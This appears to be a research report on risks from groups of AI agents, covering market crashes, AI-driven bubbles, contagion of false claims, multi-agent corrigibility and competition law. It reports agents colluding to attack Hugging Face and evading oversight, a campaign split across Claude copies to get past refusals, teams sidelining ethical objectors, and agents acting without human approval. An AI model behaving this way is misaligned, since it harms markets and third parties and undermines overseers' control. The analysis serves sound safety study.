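Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) describes a coordination game in which investors in a fund can take a smaller, certain payment now or stay for a possibly larger one later. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *Ex Machina* that language-model investors held different beliefs, which weakened their coordination and made the outcome harder to predict. Q-learning investors coordinated well, but they withdrew too much money when the fund might default, so good coordination can cause a run on a fund as well as prevent one.

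The effect of agreement also depends on whether the agents are right. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, prices moved closer to the asset's true value when language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model comments saying that its estimate of that value was 25–30% too high and that it should trade on the lower estimate. With only language models trading, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders. This result partly reflects the models following bad instructions.

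Giving agents different prompts can restore some variety, which can also make it harder for sellers to sustain a cartel. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenge earlier research that found language models' open-ended answers very similar. They argue that much of the similarity came from comparing answers to the same question with answers to unrelated ones. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

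However, models whose answers differ in meaning may still make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their text, using how well a computer could compress two models' answers together. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Once Tieman and Markou accounted for this difference in construction, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes. A company that varies its agents' prompts should therefore check whether the agents now fail on different tasks, not just whether their answers look different.

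## How do feedback and contagion among agents turn a small shock into a crisis?

Agents built on the same model can all fail at once without affecting one another. Agents that differ can also fail together if each reacts to what the others have just done. In a market, these reactions spread through prices. One agent sells, the price falls, and the fall makes another agent sell.

### How a 1% fall becomes a 10% fall

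By the formula from the previous section, if every 1% fall in price triggers sales that push the price down by a further *k*%, an initial 1% fall grows to a total of 1/(1 − *k*)% when *k* is below 1, and grows without limit when *k* is 1 or more. The table shows how quickly the fall builds up.

| Rounds of further selling | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
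| 1 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 6% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 6.9% | 11% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 8.9% | 21% |
| Without end | 2.0% | 10.0% | No limit |

A few extra sellers deepen the fall much more when *k* is already high. If 50 traders each add 0.009 to *k*, the total fall is 1.8%, and five more traders raise it to 2.0%. With 100 such traders, the fall is 10%, and five more raise it to 18%.

Buyers matter as much as sellers. Suppose sellers push the price down by 1.1% after each 1% fall, and bargain hunters push it back up by 0.6%. Then *k* is 0.5. If the bargain hunters become nervous and push it up by only 0.2%, *k* is 0.9 and the total fall is five times as large, even though the sellers behave as before.

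How fast agents react determines who has time to step in, though speed doesn't appear in the formula. With *k* at 0.9, the first 20 rounds cause about nine-tenths of the fall. Those rounds take a month if traders react once per trading day, but 20 seconds if programs react once a second.

Real price falls end even when *k* starts above 1, because sellers run out of things to sell, buyers find the price attractive or someone stops the trading. *k* may also be tiny from the start. In the previous section's simulation of savings agents, it never exceeded 0.06.

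### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The crash is a precedent for feedback between automated traders, but the trading programs of the time followed fairly simple rules, so it is weak evidence of how modern AI agents would decide.

The official account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission released that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote it at length and add an analysis of individual accounts' trades in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Share indices were already down more than 4% from the previous day's close, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Then,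 in New York time:

1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very fast and hold little for long, bought some of these contracts and later began to resell them. Other traders bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
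3. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. They were largely passing contracts to one another.
4. By 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders were left, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds.
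5. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then recovered. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23.

Some shares did far worse than the index. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier levels.

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points to a loop in the fund's own program. Its sales raised trading volume, and higher volume made it sell faster. If each contract it sold changed hands ten times within a minute, counting the first sale, the program would sell another 0.9 contracts in the next minute for every contract it had just sold. This is the same loop as before, with volume in place of price, and *k* reaches 1 when each contract changes hands about 11 times.

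The 9% limit was presumably meant to keep the order small relative to the market. It relied on the assumption that high volume means many willing buyers. That assumption failed when the volume came from traders passing on contracts they didn't want.

After the pause, the sellers kept selling, somewhat more slowly, and the buyers came back. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program was still running. Kirilenko and colleagues classified as fundamental traders those who ended the day having mostly bought or mostly sold. They found that during the fall, the fundamental sellers sold about 84,000 contracts on balance, while the fundamental buyers bought only 50,000. During the recovery, the sellers sold about 110,000 and the buyers bought about as many.

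This fits the idea that the pause gave buyers time to react, but one crash can't prove it. Prices might already have been low enough to attract buyers without the pause.

### Who or what caused it?

Researchers still disagree about how much the large order explains. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, saw "no one culprit" and also blamed bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers earlier in the afternoon (*Crash Cart*, Chilton, 2010). The data company Nanex argued that the fund always waited for buyers to accept its price, so its orders couldn't have pushed the price down directly. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found that about half of the fund's orders waited, and the rest sold at once for whatever buyers offered.

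Menkveld and Yueshen suspect, on evidence they call suggestive, that the link between the futures and stock markets broke. Normally, when futures become cheaper than the shares they track, traders buy the futures and sell the shares, so someone selling futures indirectly reaches buyers in the stock market too. If those traders stop, the seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market alone.

The role of the high-frequency traders is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 version of their paper that these traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders. The later version is more cautious and stresses that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading didn't change when prices fell. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a 75,000-contract order.

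Both versions may be right. A program that sells just before the price drops can be harmless on most days, because it only brings the drop forward by a few milliseconds. But when buyers are scarce, it can do harm by using up the last of their orders.

### Agents that profit from a bubble

The 2010 crash could have happened without anyone intending it, and Menkveld and Yueshen note that such an event can be extremely costly for the large seller. But agents that can plan might find it profitable to cause price swings on purpose.

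Dou, Goldstein and Ji, who had found that simple trading programs can learn to collude, have since studied this possibility. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises their model, and *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the simulations. Their market contains a few speculators with private information; trend-following investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall; and traders who would correct wrong prices but have limited means to do so.

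Suppose an asset trades at 100 and the speculators learn that it is worth 104:

1. They all buy heavily, at an average price of 103, and push the price above 104.
2. Trend-followers see the price rising and buy too, which raises it further.
3. The speculators sell to the trend-followers at an average price of 108.
4. The price falls back to 104.

The speculators earn 5 per unit. Of that, 4 comes from the trend-followers, who paid 108 for something worth 104, and 1 comes from the people who sold it to the speculators for 103. If the speculators had traded only on their information, they would have earned at most 1 per unit. The scheme also works in reverse after bad news, when the speculators push the price too low.

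The amplification formula suggests why strong trend-following matters here. If each 1% rise makes trend-followers push the price up by another 0.5%, the speculators must push it up 5% themselves to produce a total rise of 10%. If trend-followers add 0.9% instead, the speculators need to push it up only 1% for the same total rise.

Dou gives two reasons why coordinating on such a bubble is harder than keeping shop prices high. Once the bubble is large, each speculator does better by selling before the others, so everyone is tempted to break the plan. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that broke the plan, whereas shops can start a price war at any time.

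Dou and his co-authors describe equilibria of their model in which speculators create and exploit bubbles together, so the scheme can be stable in theory despite both obstacles. This doesn't show that a learning program would find the scheme, so they also ran simulations. When trend-following was strong, reinforcement-learning agents with a planning component found it without communicating. They used a more elaborate form of the price-trigger strategies from the collusion study, in which certain price moves set off a change in behaviour.

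Planning seems to be essential. Goldstein contrasts these agents with ordinary Q-learners, which react only to the results of past actions and did not produce the same pattern. A planning agent also estimates how its trades today will change later prices, so it can accept a worse trade now to get a better one later.

Goldstein argues that simulations like this carry over to real markets better than experiments with people, because the agents cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. That is a good point about simple learning programs, although some language models can detect tests. But the rest of the simulated market must be realistic too. A real investor who kept losing money by following trends might stop or run out of money, and then speculators would have nobody to sell to at the inflated price. Real speculators also risk investigation, since pumping up a price to sell to others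 is a familiar form of manipulation.

If agents did learn this in real markets, a pause in trading might help less than it did in 2010. In an accidental crash, a pause gives buyers time to notice that prices are too low. The planning agents already know what the asset is worth, and trend-followers might resume buying after the pause. Reducing the number of investors who blindly follow trends would remove the source of the profit.

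### What observers have seen and what they fear

Ren and colleagues report that language-model agents trade with real money in some public competitions, but nobody can say how common this is in ordinary markets. Goldstein notes that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't look for coordinated bubbles among AI traders the way Assad and colleagues looked for high margins among petrol stations.

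Warnings therefore rest mostly on theory. Danielsson (2024) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe. In the model, AI worsens existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of cash, because AI systems are fast, use common data and have more reason to act when others act. For example, a fund that might be the last to get out of a falling market should sell as soon as it expects others to. If a crisis lasts an hour, a central bank that needs a weekend to arrange a rescue would be too late to help much. Danielsson proposes that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms and prepare emergency lending that starts automatically.

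A researcher who worked on the *Ex Machina* study is more optimistic about language models, calling them the safer choice for financial stability in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab because they don't overreact. But the models had no opportunity to create a bubble in the study's simulated investment fund. The two views are compatible, since an agent that doesn't overreact when prices fall might still learn to exploit investors who do.

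Supervisors have so far said more about who must manage the risk than about how large it is. In April 2026, US banking supervisors replaced their main guidance on managing model risk. According to Ren and colleagues, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, holds a firm fully responsible for any trading algorithm it uses, including one from another company, and extends its expectations about governance and explanation to AI. Neither position is evidence that AI agents have destabilised a market. But a firm can follow ESMA's approach fully and still contribute to a crash if its agent is safe on its own but becomes dangerous when it interacts with others.

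### How a false claim spreads

Agents also react to what other agents tell them. Suppose an agent that believes a false claim passes it on to five others, and each has a 10% chance of accepting it. Each believer then creates 0.5 new ones on average. This is *k* again, so one mistaken agent leads to two believers in total. If the chance is 18%, *k* is 0.9 and the total is ten. Above 20%, the claim can keep spreading until there are no agents left to convince.

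A modest check that halves the chance of acceptance from 18% to 9% therefore cuts the expected total number of believers from ten to fewer than two.

This calculation assumes that agents judge the claim independently, but copies of one model may not. If 18% of false claims convince every copy and the rest convince none, the average chance that a copy accepts a false claim is still 18%, but 18% of false claims now spread to every copy.

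Anthropic tested how well its models cope with a lying source. One agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody had told the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

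As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models did better in all four scenarios Anthropic tried. For comparison, Anthropic also calculated the results of trusting every report and of ignoring a scout once two others had contradicted it.

The second rule would be easy to program, but it works only when several honest scouts can see the same thing. A scout that lies only about roads no one else has seen would never contradict anyone.

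### When the lone voice is right

Ignoring whoever disagrees with the group can be just as harmful as believing everyone. Suppose four agents are choosing between two houses. All four know the same three advantages of house A, and each knows a different advantage of house B. Without discussion, all four vote for A. If they pool what they know, they have four reasons for B and three for A.

Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on decisions of this kind about hiring, investment and property, 400 times for each model. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time. In groups of the other models, a majority did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If four agents voted by coin toss, at least three would choose the better option 31% of the time, so discussion gave most of these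 groups little or no advantage over chance.

Anthropic notes that groups of people fail in the same way. They talk about what everyone already knows, and someone with a new fact either doesn't mention it or drops it once the others seem to agree.

An agent that becomes more suspicious of lone sources will resist the lying scout better, but it will also dismiss the one colleague who knows something important about house B. Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering trust alone can't solve both problems. People instead rely on external safeguards: a source can lose its reputation, a court discounts testimony from witnesses with an interest in the case, and a reviewer checks an author's claims.

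Agents could at least distinguish a report that contradicts what others saw, like the lying scout's, from one that adds something others couldn't have seen, like the facts about house B. They would still need to check a new fact, but they wouldn't distrust its source just because nobody else had mentioned it.

### Copying what other agents do

Agents can spread misconduct as well as false claims. When OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face, one agent justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing it. Agents also used methods that others had shared, so the board probably gave them both a reason and the means to continue.

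It is unclear how much the board changed their behaviour. Anderson points out that an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task. He knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others, but this may be because the honest agents never saw the board. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests, so a company that kept it on might have stopped the spread earlier. OpenAI did clear the board once, without noticing what it was, but the agents later set it up again.

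Two studies from 2026 suggest that how hard such spread is to stop depends on what the agents pass to each other. According to Anderson, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the risk of misaligned ideas and behaviour spreading between agents is currently easy to reduce. He adds that this may be partly because the ideas that would catch on in a large group are hard to simulate. An idea that researchers invent for a test may be less persuasive than one that has already survived among thousands of agents.

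Weckbecker and colleagues studied how a message can influence the agent that reads it through subliminal associations, without openly stating the idea it conveys. Anderson expects this to be much harder to filter or monitor, since a filter for harmful content might detect nothing objectionable in the message.

Many agents can also start misbehaving together without influencing one another, if they all use a file or website containing something that affects them the same way. Anderson treats this as a separate route to group misbehavior. Cutting the links between agents would stop an idea from spreading, but it wouldn't stop a shared file from affecting them all. To address it, he recommends using a different model to monitor the agents, ideally one from another family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor.

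### Why the source is hard to find afterwards

A false claim can keep causing harm after its source has gone, because agents store what they learn. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent reads an altered headline about Nvidia on the first day and records that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on the third and fifth days because of that note, and would have done so even if the headline had been deleted on the second. Nobody investigates until a loss on the ninth day.

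Not every false claim changes what an agent does. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues summarise, 69% of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision, but only 27% changed the trade. The others might still have caused trouble later if the agent had saved them or passed them on.

Damage is harder to trace when several agents are involved. On a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but found the decisive step in only 14.2%. An investigator who doesn't know that step may correct the agent that made the bad trade but leave the false note in the memory of every other agent that received it.

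## Does testing each agent alone show how a group will behave?

Suppose a company lets each of its fifty purchasing agents spend up to 1,000 a day. It tests them one at a time, and every agent stays within the limit. On a busy day each agent spends 900, so the company pays 45,000 without any agent exceeding its limit.

A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. If none of fifty agents ever sends money abroad, the group doesn't either, so that property composes. Spending at most 1,000 a day doesn't compose, because fifty agents that each stay within the limit can together spend 50,000.

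Agents that are harmless alone can also cause harm together. Anderson gives the example of a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and give them to other copies of Claude. A copy that would have refused the whole campaign had no obvious reason to refuse its own part.

### When agents that accept correction form a group that doesn't

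Developers want agents to be corrigible, which means letting people correct them or switch them off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game. An agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose it thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. If the person tosses a coin, waiting is worth only 1, so the agent does better by acting.

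*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends this to several agents. An agent is individually corrigible if, when all other agents are off, it values waiting at least as much as its other options. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather act or switch itself off than wait.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rival countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables:

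| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A would appear corrigible if tested alone. A also waits if B waits. But if B acts, A gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Both waiting and both acting are therefore equilibria, and the group fails the definition. The failure is fairly mild, since both systems prefer the 6 each they get when both wait, and could perhaps agree to wait if they could talk.

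Rivalry isn't necessary for the problem to arise. In the main model, the agents and their one human overseer all receive the same payoff, and the agents differ only in what they believe it will be. They choose at the same time, know one another's beliefs and can't communicate. Each agent's belief about the value of its own action is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the overseer is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an agent on its own waits if

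|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When σ and β both equal 1, the agent asks before acting only if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. A more optimistic agent acts without asking, and a more pessimistic one switches itself off.

If two agents' actions together are worth exactly the sum of their separate values, agents that are each corrigible alone are also corrigible together. Whatever agent B does adds the same amount to the value of each of agent A's options, so it can't change which one A prefers. The same is true for any number of agents.

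Now suppose the two actions are worth 0.15 more together than separately, and each agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4. On its own, each agent waits, because 0.4 is below 0.5. But if B acts, A's action adds 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 on average, so A acts too. The same is true for B, so both acting is an equilibrium.

Even when alone, those agents were close to acting instead of waiting, so a test that measured how strongly they preferred to wait might have given some warning. A second example doesn't depend on the agents being close to acting. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60. An agent that waits gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, so each launches its own first. The only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random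 is for both to launch. By the same formula, both launching is an equilibrium whenever the expected gain and loss exceed 0.3, which is well inside the range where each agent would wait if it were alone.

These are calculations about idealised agents, not tests of language models. Agrawal and colleagues note that letting agents talk or decide one after another could make such failures rarer or more common.

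### Do teams behave less ethically than their members?

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy advised a client on a problem based on a real US enforcement case, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the other two, programmers built a news recommender for a site where false stories drew more views, and a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. The consultants had separate roles and emailed one another, while the programmers took tickets from a project manager.

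A language model scored the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 against the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. On average, proposals from teams scored 2.92 points lower than those from single agents, though they were better for the client's business. In the lending task, a bank had noticed that it earned most from poorer and minority customers who refinanced or paid late. One agent working alone refused to exploit these customers and proposed fairer loans. One team proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend this to regulators.

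The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. Other agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them.

A team that carries on without members who object will rarely refuse a request, even if each member is as likely to refuse as an agent working alone. Suppose each agent independently refuses half of all requests, and any one willing agent can finish the task. A team of five then refuses only about 3% of requests, because it refuses only when all five members do.

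Refusals explain only part of the gap. When Shen and colleagues excluded them, teams still scored 2.27 points lower. People who rated 74 of the proposals gave the teams' work 0.38 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' work, so the gap doesn't come only from the automated grader's preferences.

But the comparison changed more than the number of agents. Team members had specialised instructions and several rounds of discussion. Shen and colleagues asked the single agent to imagine the same roles debating, but it still handled the whole task. An agent working alone on only the financial projections might ignore ethics just as readily. If so, developers could find much of the problem by testing each agent separately in the narrow role it will have.

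The result also depends on the model. Sonnet 4 had similarly large gaps, but OpenAI's models had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send their emails in the right format.

### When does a group count as an agent?

One could describe the consultancy as wanting profit more than its members did. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that such a description is justified, and the group counts as an agent, if treating it as a single decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including when someone changes its circumstances. The group doesn't need a leader or a shared plan.

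A simple example is a learning system with two parts. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The critic's only goal is accuracy and the actor's only goal is a high rating, but together they behave like one agent that seeks reward.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote won, the predictions had 88.6% less error than assuming that nothing would change. They had 95.0% less error under a system that charges voters for the effect of their vote on others, but were 9.3% worse than assuming no change when one random citizen decided for each country. How a group reaches decisions can therefore affect whether it behaves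 like an agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues also require the group's behaviour to respond to its circumstances. Otherwise the criterion would be trivial, because it could count a group as a collective agent even if every outcome satisfied the group's goal equally. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't meet this requirement if its members' strategies stay fixed whatever happens. Under those conditions, shops with fixed price lists would not form a collective agent, but a cartel might if its prices responded to costs and demand as a monopolist's would.

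### Two readings of the July 2026 incident

Wijk and colleagues found that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 test agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The group may have made its members behave worse, or hundreds of agents may have acted on a shared disposition that they would have shown even without the group.

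Several findings favour the first reading. More than 90% of the 533 agents active in the group during the main part of the attack soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent can't do alone. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI.

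The second reading also has good support. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype it didn't intend to release. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so those that made contact were a small minority. The 90% is a share of agents that had largely selected themselves by looking for ways to cheat, usually on impossible tasks. Testing one agent on an impossible task might have revealed their inclination to cheat.

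Both readings can be partly right. Wijk and colleagues also think the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

Running the same model on the same tasks, with and without contact between agents, would help separate the two explanations. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the prototype, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Wijk's team also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They warn that Sol often adopted the agents' point of view, so their account of the agents' motives may be too charitable.

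### What developers test before release

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. In late August 2026, Anderson knew of only two kinds of group test in these cards: some basic tests of multi-agent ability in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena. The Arena can reveal price-fixing among a few rival sellers, but not how a large group would develop over several days or whether misconduct would spread through it. Anderson adds that single-agent tests may bring out the same bad behaviour in one agent but can't show how a wider group would develop.

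Adding more agents to an existing test wouldn't be enough, because the result also depends on who can contact whom, what each agent sees and remembers, and who decides first. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, propose a method with five stages:

1. Choose a harm to study, such as collusion or the spread of a false claim.
2. Write down a precise guess about which conditions would produce it.
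3. Build a simulation with those conditions and vary them to find out which ones matter.
4. Test remedies in the same simulation.
5. Compare the results with what happens in real systems.

They applied the method to agents reading a shared news feed. By changing the number of likes shown and the order of the posts separately, they could test which of the two made agents flock to the same items. The last stage, comparison with real cases, is probably the hardest for rare and serious failures, since there may be few such cases.

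### How much does single-agent alignment still do?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that aligned agents don't necessarily form an aligned group, and that trying to align whole groups only moves the problem, because groups in turn interact with people and institutions. This is a good reason not to rely on well-behaved agents alone, but it doesn't show that improving their behavior achieves little.

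Shen and colleagues' own results suggest that it can achieve a lot. They repeated their experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that is itself now several generations old. The table shows how ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from those of a single Opus 4.1 agent:

| Task | Team of Opus 4.1 | One Opus 4.5 | Team of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
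| News recommender | −0.14 | +0.21 | +0.07 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

With the newer model, the gap between a team and a single agent nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. The gap stayed the same for the news recommender, but the newer model raised both the team's and the single agent's scores by more than working in a team lowered them. In all three settings, a team using the newer model did about as well as a single agent using the older one, or better. A developer with a limited budget might therefore prevent more harm in tasks like these by improving the model than by redesigning the team.

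These tasks suit that approach because an agent that considers the whole request can recognise the harm. In the purchasing example, no agent sees all the purchases. Even a conscientious agent that spends 900 can't tell that the company has overspent unless it knows what the other 49 have bought.

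## Can the law reach a harm that no one agreed to cause?

The company with fifty purchasing agents can add up their spending because they all work for it, but sellers' agents in a market work for different owners. If those agents keep prices high, customers usually have to rely on competition law, which mostly punishes sellers for agreeing with one another.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

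In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, but they treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal whatever its effects. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even if they never reach an agreement.

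Neither US nor EU competition law stops a firm from watching its rivals and charging the same high price. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The EU's Court of Justice ruled the same year that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

One reason for this tolerance is that a court would struggle to say what the firms should have done instead. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. The owner of one considers a price cut, realises that the other would match it within minutes, and leaves the price alone. To outlaw that decision, a court would have to set the price itself or order the owner to ignore the rival's price.

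### Which uses of software does the law reach?

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke distinguish four ways in which software can help keep prices high. The law treats them very differently:

| Role of the software | Example | Does the law reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| It carries out an agreement between people | Poster sellers on Amazon | Yes |
| It gives competitors prices from one provider | RealPage, Cendyn | Yes if they agree to follow it, otherwise disputed |
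| It predicts how rivals will react | Amazon's Project Nessie | Undecided |
| It learns high prices unaided | Q-learning experiments | Generally no |

The poster sellers are the easy case because their software only carried out an agreement between people. They had agreed not to undercut one another on Amazon and set their repricing software accordingly. One of them, David Topkins, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2015, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined the seller Trod £163,371 in 2016.

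The law can probably also reach agents that make an agreement themselves. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that if two firms' chatbots agreed by email to raise prices, prosecutors could use the emails as direct evidence. Anthropic's agents would have left the same kind of record when they negotiated price floors over a private channel.

### When competitors share a pricing provider

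The most important US appeal ruling on shared pricing software is the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, decided on 15 August 2025. Hotel guests had sued Cendyn, whose software recommends room prices, and several hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip. The operators had adopted the software one by one over about a decade. The guests alleged that prices then rose, and that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations.

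The court upheld the dismissal of their claim. Each licence was an agreement, but only to supply and pay for software, and each hotel remained free to set its own prices. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but each still has as much reason to compete as before.

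That comparison is less convincing for prices than for check-out times. Cendyn's software also brought in competitors' public prices, and a hotel has less reason to offer a discount if its rivals can quickly see and match it. The German petrol study suggests that this can matter, since margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing software. But higher prices alone were not enough for the guests' case. They had to allege facts about how these licences affected competition on the Strip.

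They also argued that the licences collectively restrained trade. The court replied that antitrust law has no mechanism for judging independent agreements together, so it examined each licence separately, just as developers test each agent alone. This would not have revealed a harm that came only from the combination.

The ruling leaves several questions open. The court said an agreement among the hotels to follow the software would undoubtedly be illegal, but the guests had dropped their appeal on that claim. The court also said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential data with another, which the guests didn't allege. It didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding control of its prices to someone else. An owner who lets an agent set prices without approval is closer to that situation than a hotel that can reject a recommendation. According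 to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), this was the only federal appeal decision on the subject at the time, and lower courts had reached varying results.

### What the RealPage case changed

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company on 23 August 2024, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords to set rents and that some of its features limited rent cuts. The department also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

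The two sides proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. It requires RealPage to:

- stop using competitors' private data when the software calculates rents
- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old
- avoid models that estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' rents
- stop surveying the market for sensitive data, and stop discussing pricing strategies at its meetings on the software
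- accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the case against landlords.

A judge had approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The terms last seven years, but could end after four if the Justice Department decides they are no longer needed (Mondaq). RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025).

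Renters and states brought their own claims. In October 2026, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The landlord Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reports. Another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for the same amount, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

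This was expensive for the industry, but it settled little law. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says the parties consented without a trial or a ruling on any issue of fact or law. The terms also focus on private data, so landlords' agents that learned to charge high rents using public listings would not need anything RealPage has agreed to give up.

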